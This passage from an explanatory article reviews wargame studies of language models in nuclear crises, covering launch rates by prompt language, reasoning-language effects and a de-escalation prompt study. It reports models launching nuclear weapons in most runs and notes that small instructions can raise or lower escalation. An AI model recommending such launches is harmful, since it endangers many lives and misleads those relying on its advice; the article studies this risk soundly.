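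Panda and Reddie also warn that such games provide evidence about language models but very little about how people would act. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment by Max Lamparth and others in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. The experiment was a wargame between the United States and China without nuclear options. But people also choose nuclear weapons in hypothetical cases, as about half of Sagan and Valentino's American respondents did.

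### Japanese, and fifty words of instruction

Small changes in the instructions can have large effects. Touchent gave nine models the same game in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with 30 runs for each combination of language and situation. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched.

| Situation before the last move | In English | In Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% |
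| Level | 93% | 17% |
| Already winning | 40% | 0% |

When Gemini 3.1 Pro was already winning, its launch rate fell from 53 to 13 per cent in Japanese. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of language.

Touchent then kept the prompt in English but told Claude Sonnet to reason in Japanese. It launched in 37 per cent of runs, compared with 93 per cent when told to reason in English. The language of the reasoning therefore mattered more than the language of the question. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts connect nuclear weapons more closely with their victims. The Japanese reasoning did mention moral costs and human lives more often, although the prompt mentioned neither. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the AI companies can check it against the training data.

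A less noticed result is at least as worrying. Claude Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of the English runs in that situation when given no instruction about how to reason, and in 93 per cent when told to write out its analysis in English, the language of the prompt. An officer could add such an instruction without realising that it might affect the advice.

Instructions can also make a model more cautious. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, used a wargame that Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues built in 2024. A model plays eight countries over 14 days, and each action has an escalation score, with nuclear attacks scoring highest. Elbaum and Panter added fewer than 50 words telling the model to consider ways to de-escalate before acting. The average score fell by 57 per cent, and nuclear actions disappeared from all ten runs. Almost eliminating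 the randomness in the model's answers cut the score by 48 per cent.

They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence is thin, because they tested one small model, Mistral 7B, and didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A model that always advises restraint can also be exploited, as GPT-5.2 was in Payne's games without deadlines. And if 50 words of instructions can halve escalation, other instructions can presumably increase it, so someone would have to check the instructions as carefully as the model.

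None of these experiments tested a system that a government uses, with its own data, instructions and staff. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also replaced the models Payne tested with newer ones, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The newer models may be more or less cautious, and the percentages for the old ones don't show which. A military that relied on such advice would have to repeat the tests on its own system, and again whenever the supplier updated the model.
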